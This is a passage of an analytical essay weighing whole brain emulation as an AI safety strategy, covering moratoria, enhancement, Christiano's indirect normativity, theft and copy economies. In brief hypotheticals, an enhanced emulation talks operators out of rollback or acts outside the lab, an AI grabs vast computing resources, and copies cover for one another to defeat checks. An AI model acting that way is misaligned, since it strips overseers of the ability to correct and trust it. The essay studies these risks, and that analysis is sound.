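During such a halt, existing AI systems could continue the measurable part of alignment research and might also do much of the neuroscience needed for emulation. Nobody could tackle the harder part of alignment research by building a smarter AI, so trusted people would be more valuable. Emulation might also cost less, because a halt would leave many AI chips without their most profitable use, and renting them could become much cheaper than the $2 an hour in djbinder's estimate.

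Enforcement would be awkward, however, because fifty emulated researchers would need a million AI chips, and inspectors would have to make sure nobody used those chips to train a forbidden model. A treaty that simply banned large clusters would ban emulation too.

Faster researchers help most if the moratorium lasts long enough to build and use emulations, but not long enough for biological researchers to solve alignment alone. A fragile moratorium will probably collapse before anyone finishes an emulation. There is little hurry if the moratorium is secure, and ordinary researchers can do the work at $200 an hour. Emulation could also help during a long moratorium if alignment is too hard for biological researchers at any speed, but then the emulated researchers would need abilities that the originals lack.

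In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). These steps fall short of a moratorium but could make one easier to negotiate later.

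Pauses so far have been short. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it paused one kind of training for two weeks and held its largest planned training run until 28 August. Even the most optimistic schedule for emulation after AGI takes about six months. Governments would have to enforce a longer halt, and the US government currently seems unwilling. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026) that the president had promised not to hold the industry back.

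### What an early investment might be worth

djbinder built a simple model of whether money spent on emulation before AGI would be worthwhile. It assumes that a moratorium begins around the time of AGI and has the same chance of collapsing every month. If h is the monthly collapse rate, the probability that the moratorium survives for t months is

e^(−ht)

Suppose that emulations take T months to build, and that earlier investment brings them forward by D months. The investment matters only if the moratorium collapses in the period between the earlier date and the later one. The probability of that is

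V = e^(−h(T−D)) − e^(−hT)

When D is small, this is close to hD × e^(−hT). It is largest when h = 1/T, which means that the moratorium lasts on average exactly as long as emulations take to build. At that collapse rate,

V ≈ D / (eT)

where e is about 2.718. djbinder sets T at 12 months and guesses that an extra $100 million would save 0.3 months, or nine days. The maximum is therefore 0.3 / (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. He lowers this to 0.3%, because the collapse rate is unlikely to be the most favourable one.

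The other inputs are guesses too. He gives a 10% chance that emulated people would be useful for safety in a way that nothing cheaper could match, and a 10% chance that, if so, the world could agree on a moratorium. In that case, he assumes, having emulations before the collapse would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points, or 1,000 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). The expected benefit of the $100 million is

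0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points

This is a reduction in risk of three in a million, or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars.

The model multiplies its inputs, so changing any one of them changes the answer by about the same factor. Each row of this table changes one input.

| Assumption | Basis points per billion dollars |
|---|---|
| djbinder's inputs | 0.3 |
| The most favourable collapse rate | 0.9 |
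| 30% chance of a moratorium instead of 10% | 0.9 |
| Investment saves three months instead of nine days | 3 |
| Emulations take three years to build instead of one | 0.1 |
| 1% chance that emulations are useful instead of 10% | 0.03 |
| Emulations cut risk by 1 percentage point instead of 10 | 0.03 |

Combining several optimistic assumptions (the most favourable collapse rate, a saving of one month, and 30% for each of the two probabilities) gives a result of about 28 basis points per billion dollars, more than 90 times djbinder's figure. Equally reasonable changes in the other direction would make the result negligible. The model is therefore more useful for showing which assumptions a conclusion depends on than for producing an estimate.

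A saving of three months is probably the easiest of the optimistic changes to defend, but only if AGI comes after researchers already have a working mouse emulation, which would cost much more than $100 million. If the build time includes long-term testing, three years seems at least as plausible as one.

The model is too generous in one respect, because it counts the full benefit as soon as the emulations exist. Emulated researchers would need time to solve something. If they need W months, the moratorium has to last for T + W months, and the maximum value falls to

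D / (e(T + W))

A year of research after a year of building would therefore halve the maximum. In that year of research, the 50 researchers in the earlier example could also complete their 250 researcher-years, if they could run at five times real time.

djbinder's conclusion depends on the size of the investment. He assumes that $10 million would save half as much time as $100 million, which raises the return to 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, and he thinks this might be good enough to fund. For $1 billion he expects a saving of only half a month and a return of 0.05, which he considers well below what a funder should accept.

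## Strategic argument: enhanced emulations and emulations as a guide to human values

An emulated person who costs tens of thousands of dollars an hour is a poor substitute for a hired researcher. The cost matters less for two other proposals, which need only a few emulated people, or perhaps none. In one, engineers make an emulated person more and more intelligent and hope that the person's values survive. In the other, an AI takes its goals from what a person would conclude after very long reflection.

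### Making a good person smarter

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses four ways to give a powerful AI acceptable motives. Developers could write its values directly, confine its interests to a narrow job such as answering questions, or give it a procedure for working out its own values. Danaher (2014) notes in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* that these three assume an AI designed from scratch. The fourth, augmentation, starts with a mind that already has the right motives, most obviously a human one, and increases its abilities.

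According to the summary *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, the philosopher said that building AI by extending brain emulation is attractive because the AI would at least begin with something like our values. Even the essay that calls emulation research net-harmful by default accepts that a finished emulation could increase its own intelligence and might then end the danger from unaligned AI.

Engineers could change several things, and some changes are much more drastic than others.

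Extra speed changes the person less than other enhancements do, because the same brain model runs on faster hardware. But someone who thinks five times faster still makes the same mistakes and makes them sooner.

Better memory might come from a link to a database, or from altering the rules by which synapses keep their changes. Altering those rules would affect everything the person learned afterwards.

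New neurons could in principle give the person abilities that no human has. They would be useless until the person learned to use them, so a model with frozen weights couldn't benefit. They would also be expensive, because the memory needed for synapses determines the number of chips. Doubling the synapses would raise djbinder's central estimate from 20,000 chips to 40,000, and the price to $80,000 an hour.

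The riskiest option is self-modification, where the emulated person edits their own brain model. Someone who found their caution tiresome could reduce it, and this less cautious version of them would then decide what to change next.

### Would the values survive?

Drugs and small genetic differences can already alter personality, and adding neurons is a much bigger intervention than a drug. A commenter on *Superintelligence 14*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, adds that brain injuries can change a person's character dramatically and that new abilities might destabilise whatever keeps a mind under control. This commenter would rather enhance an engineered AI that people had tested for years, because its values would be easier to trace. djbinder also expects changes to an emulated brain to be harder to interpret than changes to a system whose architecture developers control.

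Danaher describes two ways augmentation could go wrong. First, the original person may have flaws that each enhancement magnifies. He writes that it might be wonderful to enhance Florence Nightingale but a nightmare to enhance Hitler. Second, the person may start out kind but change their mind during enhancement. Danaher imagines a super-rational human who comes to believe that it is wrong to bring new people into existence (anti-natalism) and that the best outcome is for humanity to end.

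The anti-natalist is a harder case than the magnified flaw because it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong. The enhancement may have damaged the person's compassion, or the person may have followed the same compassion to a conclusion that the rest of us haven't thought of. Adults hold many values they would have rejected at the age of eight, and few people regard that change as corruption. A team would have to distinguish damage from growth in someone more intelligent than any of its members.

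The natural reply is to enhance emulations slowly. Engineers could make one small change to a copy, run it beside an unmodified version, compare the two over months, and restore the old version if something looked wrong. This is an advantage of software, since nobody can do it with a biological brain, but it works only under strong assumptions.

First, damage has to show up during the test. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of harming the person's values in a way that no test detects, and that these chances are independent. The probability that the values survive 100 changes is

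0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Comparing each version only with the one before it makes this worse, because a hundred shifts, each too small to notice, can add up to a large one. The team could keep comparing new versions with the original person, but the enhanced person's reasons would gradually become too hard for the original to follow.

Second, there has to be enough time to test the changes. If each of the 100 changes is tested for six months of the person's life, the tests take 50 years, or ten calendar years if the emulation runs at five times real time. Running one modified and one unmodified copy throughout would cost about $7 billion at djbinder's central price, even if the additions needed no extra chips. Testing different changes on different copies at once would be quicker, but two changes that are harmless separately may be harmful together, as two drugs can be.

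Finally, the operators must still be able to undo an enhancement. They can easily restore an earlier copy of the emulation, but a highly intelligent emulation might persuade them not to, or might already have acted outside the laboratory. Restoring the earlier copy may also mean deleting someone who wants to go on living.

These assumptions seem reasonable for modest improvements, such as a better memory for what one has read. They become much less believable as the person approaches superintelligence, which the proposal needs. As djbinder points out, other developers would also have to stop improving ordinary AI in the meantime, even though ordinary AI would be more capable and easier to improve. The tests in this example alone would require a halt of ten years or more.

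### Christiano's imaginary philosopher

The second proposal is less demanding because the person never has to become superintelligent or take charge of anything. It is a form of indirect normativity, which EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, set out to make this precise. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, didn't consider the result an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that it was the first exact goal, to his knowledge, that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without any caveats. His summary and replies in *Formalizing value extrapolation* show how it works:

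1. Researchers record data about one person's brain. They define H as a mathematical model of that brain, which a brute-force search could in principle find by looking for a program that explains the recordings.
2. They define T, an imaginary computer with unlimited power and memory. This is easy to specify exactly, for example as a version of the Python programming language that never runs out of memory.
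3. They define a situation in which H uses T for as long as H likes. The person could build a pleasant place to live, create colleagues, simulate whole worlds and study ethics for centuries.
4. At the end, the person outputs a single number, U.
5. The real AI takes whichever action a gives the highest expected value of U, written E(U | a).

An AI in our world can affect the number that the imaginary computation produces because the person inside it has unlimited computing power. They can simulate a world like ours, find the AI in it, watch what it does, and choose a high number if they approve. Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* gives a shorter version, in which the utility of a world is how good he would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection.

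The search in the first step needs a way to choose between the many programs that fit the same recordings. One participant in a related discussion, *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, describes using the universal prior, which favours short programs. In its simplest form, a program of length ℓ bits gets a weight of

2^(−ℓ)

so each extra bit halves the weight. The same participant admits that it is unclear how to separate the person from the rest of the world that produced the data. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already examined what can go wrong when people try to specify a human mathematically. One danger is that another agent could control the person's surroundings, and therefore the result, without the person realising.

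### A definition or an actual emulation?

Christiano's proposal has two readings. In the first, researchers scan someone, run the emulation and ask for its verdict, which requires all the technology described in the earlier sections. In the second, they give an AI only the definition of U and let it estimate the answer, so nobody has to run an emulation.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares U to the number of primes below 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰. That number is easy to define but too large for anyone to count. Mathematicians still know a lot about it, including that roughly one in 9 × 10²⁹ numbers below that limit is prime. An AI might likewise be confident that a thoughtful person would condemn torture, without simulating a single neuron.

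*Superintelligence* (2020), a chapter summary, retells a similar example from Bostrom in which an AI must maximise the values described in a sealed envelope that it can't yet open. The AI can still make reasonable guesses about those values from other things humans have written.

*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* argues that using emulations as a guide to human values leaves the main problem unsolved, whether the emulations are real or hypothetical. Non-human AI will probably exist before anyone can emulate a human brain. If the emulation is only hypothetical, someone still has to explain how the AI will work out what the emulation would say. The essay recommends studying how people make decisions, idealising that process by their own standards, and building the result into an AI. One reply is that people can guess what they will think tomorrow, so a strong AI should manage something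 similar. This is a fair reply for simple questions, such as those about torture, but a weak one for what someone would believe after centuries of philosophy.

*Formalizing value extrapolation* raises the sharper objection that an AI may fail to draw conclusions that seem obvious to its designers. Suppose researchers replaced the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover them. H would still have an exact definition, since an unlimited search could recover the recordings. People could still say that torture is probably bad according to U, because they know the hash came from a human. But an AI that had only the formal definition couldn't work this out.

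Christiano replied that the AI could use people's understanding of one another, or ask them. The critic doubted that an early AI would know what to ask. This doubt looks weaker now that language models can predict ordinary moral judgements quite well.

Another worry is that the AI might seize enormous computing resources to work out U before it knew whether people would mind. One commenter thought that an AI able to see the need for this would probably also see that it should avoid destroying anything valuable. That may be right, but it requires the AI to guess correctly about human values at the start. *Superintelligence 14* includes a related suggestion that an AI should aim to satisfy whatever goals the reflection would produce, rather than to carry out the reflection for its own sake. It could then avoid a detailed simulation if the simulated people might suffer.

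A more basic problem with the definition-only version is that developers currently have no reliable way to train an AI to pursue a mathematical goal like U, however carefully someone defines it. *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment* includes a comment that groups later proposals, PreDCA and QACI, with the hope of getting "the uploads to do the hard work", because all of them aim for a simple method that has to work only once. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is less elegant but keeps people involved throughout, so they have chances to correct their mistakes.

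### Whose brain, and what would isolation do to it?

Choosing the person to emulate would be extremely controversial, as *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* says. They would need to be decent and clever enough to organise centuries of research without losing their way, and nobody knows how to test for those qualities.

Even with the right person, modelling choices could affect the verdict. In the same essay's example, the author is less charitable when hungry, so perhaps the model should leave hunger out. But knowing what it is like to suffer may be part of why people care about others, so a model that could never be hungry might care less. Arbital's *Faithful simulation* explains why engineers can't avoid such choices. An emulation's behaviour will never match the original's exactly, so someone has to decide which features of the brain are important to preserve, and that is partly a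 judgement about values.

Isolation is another concern. One commenter asked Christiano to imagine being kidnapped, put in a box and told to spend the rest of his life on one moral question. The commenter suggested that such a person might become resentful, develop a mental illness after the first ten years and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would have unlimited computing power and would probably begin by creating a pleasant home and a community.

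That solves loneliness but creates other problems. Someone with complete control of their surroundings might spend eternity on pleasure instead of ethics. Small early choices about the environment could greatly change who they became. They would also have to create a whole society and keep its values stable, which another commenter thought was far too much for one person. Christiano himself conceded that the person would soon realise their situation was hypothetical, and said that if this happened to him, his views about the moral importance of hypothetical people would change.

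A commenter pointed out that the simulated people might eventually put their own welfare first and direct the AI to serve them instead of us. This could matter a great deal if human values are partly selfish. A copy can be exactly as selfish as the original and still want different things, because it cares about its own welfare rather than the original's.

Using many brains would make the result more representative. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* prefers coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should follow what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. But someone must still choose how to combine what different people want. A commenter in the *Superintelligence* reading group describes people who want as many children as possible and people who want to preserve a pristine environment. More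 reflection might moderate both groups' views, but they might never agree, and no member of either group could speak for the other.

Small errors could also have large consequences. The 2023 essay raises the concern that reflection might settle on a goal, U′, that is close to the right one, U. A weak AI would act much the same under either goal, but a very powerful one would pursue U′ to extremes where the two goals diverge.

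### What cheaper sources can't supply

In a less ambitious version, researchers would study an emulated person as a working example of human values and use what they learned to train an ordinary AI. djbinder doubts they would learn much. Language models trained on human writing already contain detailed information about what people value, and researchers can interview living people without subjecting them to a fatal brain scan. Neuroscientists may also discover how the brain forms values long before anyone completes an emulation.

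This seems right about what people value now. A survey of thousands of living people is cheaper than one emulation and represents humanity better. A lack of information also isn't the main difficulty. According to the chapter summary of *Superintelligence*, a superintelligent AI should easily understand what people intend, and the challenge is to make it care about that.

The claim is less convincing for reflection. A language model can predict what someone would believe after 500 years of thought, but nobody could check the prediction. An emulated person could in principle do the thinking, but at five times real time this would cost about $35 billion and take a century, too long to guide the first powerful AI systems. djbinder calls long reflection the hardest case to emulate, speed up and validate.

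A shorter experiment might still provide evidence that surveys and language models can't. A laboratory could start ten copies of one person from the same moment, give them the same moral question, and vary only their companions and the order in which they met the arguments. Five years of thought each would cost about $3.5 billion and take one year at fivefold speed. If the copies agreed, that would be some evidence that this person's values settle at a stable endpoint. If they disagreed widely after only five years, it would be much harder to believe that Christiano's U, or any other account of what someone "would value on reflection", picks out one answer for an AI to follow.

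## Risk arguments: partial success, theft, copying and a later AI transition

Most of the hopes for emulation depend on a project that produces a faithful copy. Many ambitious projects stop partway, and half-finished emulation research might help people building AI more than people trying to make it safe. A finished emulation would bring different dangers. Because it would be software, thieves could steal it and anyone with enough chips could copy it. Somebody would presumably still build superhuman AI afterwards.

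### Brain-inspired AI as a by-product

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a "technology coupling", where work on one technology predictably leads to another. He worried that emulation research would lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows parts of the brain's design without copying any particular brain. He expected neuromorphic AI to come first, followed by crude emulations with distorted, roughly human minds, and then by copies that keep a person's beliefs, desires and personality.

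Eth (2017) compares three routes to AGI: building it from scratch, basing it loosely on the brain, and emulating one person. Bostrom considered the brain-based route the most dangerous. Its builders would copy mechanisms they only partly understood, so instilling chosen values in the system would be harder than in one they had designed themselves. The system would also lack the compassion that a copied person might bring. Someone could therefore prefer emulation to ordinary AI and still oppose emulation research, because the research might produce brain-based AGI.

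Salamon identifies the same problem in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. Emulation needs hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in all three also speeds up brain-like AI. Of the claims in her case, she was least sure that extra funding could make emulation arrive first. She and Luke Muehlhauser also wrote up a 2011 workshop on questions like this one. In *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress toward a positive Singularity?*, an online discussion of the workshop, one participant was more hopeful, guessing that emulation offered more research topics that wouldn't help neuromorphic AI much, but admitted to knowing little about the field.

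The essay that calls emulation research net-harmful by default makes the argument much more general:

1. A human emulation has many parts, such as accurate neurons, learning rules, brain regions and slow chemistry, and some are far harder to get right than others.
2. For years, therefore, researchers will be able to emulate pieces of a brain but not a person.
3. AI developers can use the pieces. They don't need a human result, so they can fill the gaps with machine learning.
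4. Usefulness is easier to train than decency, because developers can measure whether a system completes a task much more easily than whether it is humane.
5. The research will therefore make AI more capable long before it produces anyone trustworthy, and it may never get that far.

According to the essay, partial success is harmful anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problems solved. A "partial emulation" in this sense could be just a model of one neuron that stays accurate for days.

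The author rejects several ways to avoid the problem. A project could keep its partial results secret, but it would need many specialists for many years, and some would leave and take their knowledge with them. A project could copy brains without trying to understand them, but a team that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex. A project could also leave learning out of the emulation, but the emulation would then be accurate for perhaps half a minute of thought, and language models are already about as useful as that.

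One reader replied that a sensible project would start with flies and mice, and that an emulated mouse would never become a superintelligence however long it ran. The author answered that a rival could take the emulated mouse cortex, make it many times larger and train it like any other AI.

Steps 1 and 2 seem right, since the fly models already work for feeding and fail for learning. Step 3 is much less certain. The author concedes that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and says this is because neuroscience hasn't got very far. That may be true, but it leaves the argument without a clear historical example. The author also says that a company called Flourish has $500 million and wants to find the brain's "core algorithm", which shows that somebody would try to use the pieces, but not that the pieces would work.

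### Which neuroscience helps safety?

Byrnes, whose eight examples made him doubt uploading, agrees that a project aimed at a complete human emulation would probably do harm, but he doesn't accept that this is true of everything such a project might do. He wants much more connectomics because he thinks a wiring diagram would reveal a lot about the part of the brain that matters for alignment and little about the part that AI developers want.

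The cortex is the part of the brain AI developers want, and Byrnes believes it runs one large and fairly uniform learning algorithm. Neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, as well as the MICrONS map and atlases of gene activity. A whole-brain map would add little to these, and because it records a single moment, it would not show how the animal learns.

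The other part, which Byrnes calls the Steering Subsystem, contains the innate drives. It includes a few thousand small groups of neurons, many of them in the hypothalamus, that do particular jobs such as keeping track of loneliness. He estimates that laboratories characterise about ten of these groups a year, so 3,000 groups would take 300 years at that rate. Researchers could use a connectome to work out where to look for the cells that produce compassion, though it wouldn't identify those cells by itself.

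Byrnes wants to know how the brain's drives produce kindness because he expects some future AI to learn from rewards, as brains partly do. To have a product, its developers will have to work out how to make it learn well, but they can build a capable system without working out which rewards would make it kind. Research on this question could therefore help alignment without bringing AGI much closer.

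The essay's author was not persuaded, arguing that work that stays away from the core of intelligence may be safe to publish but will also fail to explain what keeps a very intelligent mind's values stable. The author added that people have often promised a lot of safety for a little extra capability, and that funders have been bad at telling when the promise was false. Byrnes replied that this record is a reason to examine each proposal sceptically, not to reject them all, since almost any useful alignment paper carries some small risk of advancing AI.

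Byrnes makes the stronger argument on connectomics, because he says what the new data would add and whom it would help. His timetable is a bigger weakness. He hopes for a bare-bones human connectome around 2040, or 2050 if funding is poor, and researchers would then need years to make sense of it. Many forecasts put AGI earlier than that. A mouse connectome could come sooner, but researchers would then have to show that mouse drives are a good guide to human ones.

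*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 roadmap by Mineault, Zanichelli, Payne and others, proposes a wider range of approaches, including copying how the senses represent the world, so that small changes to an image don't fool an AI; training AI on recordings of brain activity; inferring the brain's reward signals; and using neuroscientists' methods to interpret artificial networks. Few of these require a finished emulation, so alignment researchers could benefit even if emulation never works. Some would also make AI more capable. A system that copes well with unfamiliar images is safer, but it is also a better product, so companies would want it even without the safety benefit.

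The 2024 workshop in Berkeley covered similar topics, and its report (Foresight Institute, 2024) lists a talk on connectomics and AI safety. The report also has a section on "lo-fi" approaches to emulation, which the net-harm argument gives the most reason to avoid because they rely so heavily on training. In its general case for the field, Foresight Institute expects emulation to "advance our understanding of human nature" in a way that enables alignment. It says little about how this would happen, so Byrnes's proposal, which identifies specific cells, is more useful.

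### How much sooner would AGI come?

djbinder's memo tries to put a number on the harm. It estimates how much of AI's progress comes from neuroscience, and multiplies this by the share of the relevant neuroscience that a $100 million investment in emulation would represent:

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The investment would therefore bring AGI forward by about a day. This estimate doesn't depend on how many years away AGI is, because two effects cancel out. A longer wait leaves more AI progress for neuroscience to speed up, but it also makes $100 million a smaller share of what everyone spends in the meantime.

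The 3% is a judgement based on history. By a generous count, neuroscience contributed to about 20% of the major ideas behind modern AI over the whole history of the field, about 5% over the past 15 years and almost none over the past five. Zero is the most likely figure in djbinder's view, and 3% is an average that allows for surprises. The highest estimate, 10%, corresponds to a 20% chance per decade that AI stalls and a discovery about the brain moves it forward by five years. Combined with a higher guess for the investment's share of neuroscience, this gives about four days.

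The calculation assumes that a dollar of emulation research is no more useful to AI than a dollar of other computational neuroscience. The net-harm essay disputes this, because emulation researchers have to find the learning rules that most neuroscientists can ignore. If their work were ten times as relevant to AI as the average, the investment would save AI developers eight days.

Even a single day may be too much. djbinder calls it negligible, but the benefit of the same $100 million is tiny too, at 0.03 basis points of existential risk. The investment does more harm than good if losing 0.8 days before AGI costs more than that. Scaled up to a year, the break-even point is

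0.03 × 365 / 0.8 ≈ 14 basis points, or 0.14 percentage points

On djbinder's numbers, someone who believes an extra year of preparation would reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.14 percentage points should therefore oppose the investment. Many people who worry about AI believe a year would reduce it by far more. The inputs are too rough to settle whether the investment is a good idea, but a small harm that happens in every future can easily outweigh a benefit that depends on a moratorium.

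### Does the old worry still matter?

When Bostrom and Salamon raised the problem, it was reasonable to think that AI researchers might need to learn from the brain. Since then, developers have trained large networks on text and computer-generated feedback to build systems that write software and do some research, which required almost no new brain data. One critic of the net-harm essay argued that AI companies already have no trouble improving their systems, so a leak from an emulation laboratory would make little difference.

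The essay replies that people who want to build an emulation to protect the world from AI must think a human brain can do something important that AI can't. If so, the project will put that ability into a computer, and AI developers may get hold of it before the emulation is finished. If AI already has every ability that matters, the emulation has nothing to contribute.

This argument works well against the plan in which an emulated person improves their own intelligence and overtakes everyone else. It works less well against plans that need only a trustworthy person. Developers can't make an AI more powerful by copying a person's honesty, and an emulation could be valuable for its motives even if AI already surpassed it in ability.

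Under a moratorium, though, the worry is as serious as ever. People learn from a few examples far better than current AI does, and emulation research might reveal better ways for AI to do it. Such discoveries would make forbidden AI cheaper to build in secret, and inspectors would find them much harder to detect than chips. Emulation's supporters can't easily dismiss this risk, because the case for emulation is strongest under a moratorium.

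### Stolen computers and stolen people

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) ask what would make the arrival of working emulations catastrophic, and they give surprising weight to ordinary computer security.

An emulated population can grow as fast as it can get computers to run on. If owners can control their machines, anyone who wants more emulated workers has to buy or rent hardware, and other people can see the build-up and respond. If processor time is easy to steal, a group could break into other people's data centres and fill them with copies of its own members. Governments that feared this would have a reason to strike first. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore expect emulation to be comparatively safe if property rights in computing are enforceable, and destabilising if they are not.

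The danger from theft depends on how much hardware each emulated person needs. At djbinder's central estimate of 20,000 chips, a thief who captured a cluster of 100,000 H100s could run five people, too few to pose much of a military threat. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power suggests that emulation might one day be efficient enough to need only eight chips per person, in which case the same cluster could run 12,500.

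This is also why Eckersley and Sandberg think it would be safer for emulation to come sooner. When processors are slow, the first emulations are few and expensive, and society has time to adjust. If scientists solve the last neuroscience problem after fast, cheap computers are already plentiful, the number of emulations could explode. Eckersley and Sandberg's advice may have come too late, since djbinder expects the world to have enough AI chips to run 2,000 emulations by the end of 2026 and 5,000 by the end of 2027. If AGI comes first, there could be enough chips for far more by the time anyone has an emulation to run.

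They make a weaker suggestion that scanning should come before neuroscientists fully understand the brain, since this would increase the number of emulations at the start. Presumably this would help because scans of many different people would already be stored, so no single person's copies would dominate. The suggestion also suits critics of technology coupling, because AI developers could make little use of a scan that nobody can interpret.

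Eckersley and Sandberg write about stolen processor time, but a thief could also steal an emulated person. Besides wronging the victim, this might harm an alignment laboratory more than losing processor time, because an emulated researcher would know the laboratory's methods and secrets. A thief could question one copy of the researcher, delete it if it refused to talk, and try a different approach on another copy, which would not remember the first attempt.

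For the moment, size is some protection. The unpruned model fills about 3.5 petabytes, so over a connection of 10 gigabits a second the theft would take

3.5 × 10¹⁵ bytes × 8 ÷ 10¹⁰ bits a second ≈ 2.8 million seconds, or 32 days

The steps that make emulated people affordable would also make them easier to steal. A competent security team ought to notice the month-long transfer of an undistilled emulation, and the thief would still need tens of thousands of chips to run it. A distilled copy of 500 gigabytes could be transferred in about seven minutes.

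Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour developing emulation in the open. They think open science and free software would make it safer if computers can be made secure. One plausible reason is that no single company or government could then surprise everyone else with the technology. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness may make things worse, because attackers would have the software too.

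Their recommendation to publish the code and methods conflicts with the net-harm argument. Publication would spread power more evenly among people who want emulations, but it would also give AI developers every partial result. A laboratory could publish its security tools and safety tests while keeping its learning rules private, but outsiders would need those rules to check that the emulation was faithful.

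### Copies that act as one

Even with perfect security, copying could change how people compete. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms* that the most successful emulations would be groups of related copies, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group. He calls such a group a superorganism, after colonies of ants and bees.

In the earlier example of 50 emulated researchers, an employer could cut the cost of an hour's work from $35,000 to $8,000 by starting a rested copy every morning and deleting it every evening. Most people would object to being deleted, and might resist or do the job badly. Someone who thinks of their copies as a single self, and of deletion as losing a day's memories, might accept this arrangement. An employer with such workers gets over four times as much work for the same money.

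If employers keep spending more on whichever workers give better value, the willing copies soon take over. Let r be the ratio of the two groups' output per dollar, and suppose that each group's budget grows in proportion to its output. After n rounds of reinvestment,

(willing ÷ unwilling) after n rounds = (willing ÷ unwilling) at the start × rⁿ

With r = 4.4, a group that starts as 1% of the workforce grows to almost 80% after four rounds. Real employers wouldn't behave so mechanically, but the example shows that a rare trait can spread quickly when employers can duplicate anyone who has it. Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala also trace most of a superorganism's advantages to easy duplication and the ability to preserve individuals with useful traits.

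Copying could also make loyalty easier to test. An organisation could offer a bribe to a hundred copies of one person, see how many accept, delete them all and employ a fresh copy that knows nothing about the test. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order. Replacing them with a million copies of one reliable supporter would leave a dictator dependent on one person's character, which the dictator could test as often as they liked.

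Shulman argues that the internal coordination of such groups could raise the risk that they override human values. It could also help solve global coordination problems. For example, two governments might keep an AI treaty if both trusted copies of the same inspector to report violations.

Hanson's response, *Shulman On Superorgs*, describes the paper as supporting the idea that a single, well-integrated power will soon rule the world. Hanson considers this much less likely because he thinks large groups are hard to coordinate. Identical values wouldn't remove all the difficulty. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and a group of a million would still have to decide what to do, pass on information and notice its mistakes. A commenter on the exchange pointed out that governments already break up monopolies and might do the same to clans of copies.

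The selection argument also depends on a large population, strong competition and employers who are free to copy and delete. A laboratory with 50 emulated researchers at $17.5 billion a year would have none of these. It would still face a smaller version of the problem. Copies of one person might cover for one another, so checks that rely on them would be much weaker than they appeared. This is another reason to scan several people.

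### Hanson's economy of copies

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) gives the most detailed account of what might happen if emulations (he calls them "ems") became cheap before any other kind of human-level AI. He assumes that scanning works, that nobody understands the copied brains well enough to redesign them, and that ordinary economics still applies.

The central result concerns wages. A company that can earn more from a copied worker than it costs to run one will make another copy. As the number of workers N rises, the wage w that an extra worker can command falls, and copying stops only when

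w(N) = c

where c is the cost of running one emulation for an hour. Wages therefore fall to subsistence level, except that subsistence now means hardware, energy and cooling instead of food. Since c keeps falling as computers improve, biological people could no longer live on what they earned from work.

Several other predictions follow. Employers mostly copy the best workers they can find, so the great majority of ems descend from fewer than a thousand people. Ems work most of the time, usually much faster than biological humans, and often make short-lived copies of themselves for a single task. The economy doubles every month or so. Biological humans own a large share of it at first, and those with investments can live well on them. The whole era may last only one or two calendar years before something else replaces it.

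On today's cost estimates, this world is a long way off. An emulation that costs $40,000 an hour would have to become 200 times cheaper to compete with a knowledge worker who costs $200 an hour. If the cost halved every two years, that would take about 15 years, which would give society some warning, as Eckersley and Sandberg hoped.

A more damaging objection is that AI will probably be able to do the same jobs first. Hanson's premise that it won't looked more reasonable in 2016 than it does now. Once AI can do those jobs, no employer will pay a copied human more than the price of AI, so the em economy never begins.

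Hanson's assumptions about institutions are questionable too. Governments could tax copying, limit the number of copies or require a decent standard of living for each one. A country that did so would lose business to countries that didn't, so the limits might need international agreement, but the low wages Hanson predicts are not inevitable. He also assumes that ems would respect the property of biological humans, who would be slower and vastly outnumbered. His argument for this is good, since ems would depend on property law in their own dealings and would be reluctant to weaken it. But if computers are easy to steal, property law may fail even among ems.

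Finally, competition could change people even if nobody redesigns their brains. Salamon says in her talk that values can be lost through long competition, and cites an essay by Bostrom about a world where job skills can be engineered separately from the human traits that normally come with them. She also suggests that people could try variations on an emulation and copy whichever worked best, much as evolution does. After enough rounds, the resulting emulations might be excellent at their jobs but care about little else, which would defeat the purpose of starting with a human.

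### Two transitions instead of one

Bostrom also argues against hurrying emulation because it wouldn't end AI research. Salamon argues that if human researchers can design AGI, simulated humans can design it faster. The world would therefore go through a transition to emulation and then a second transition to AI, and a catastrophe could occur in either. If AI comes first, the world has to survive only one dangerous transition, because a well-behaved superintelligence could presumably manage the arrival of emulation safely.

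Let a be the risk of catastrophe if AI comes first, e the risk of the transition to emulation, and b the risk of the later AI transition if the world survives the first one. With emulation first, the total risk is

e + (1 − e) × b

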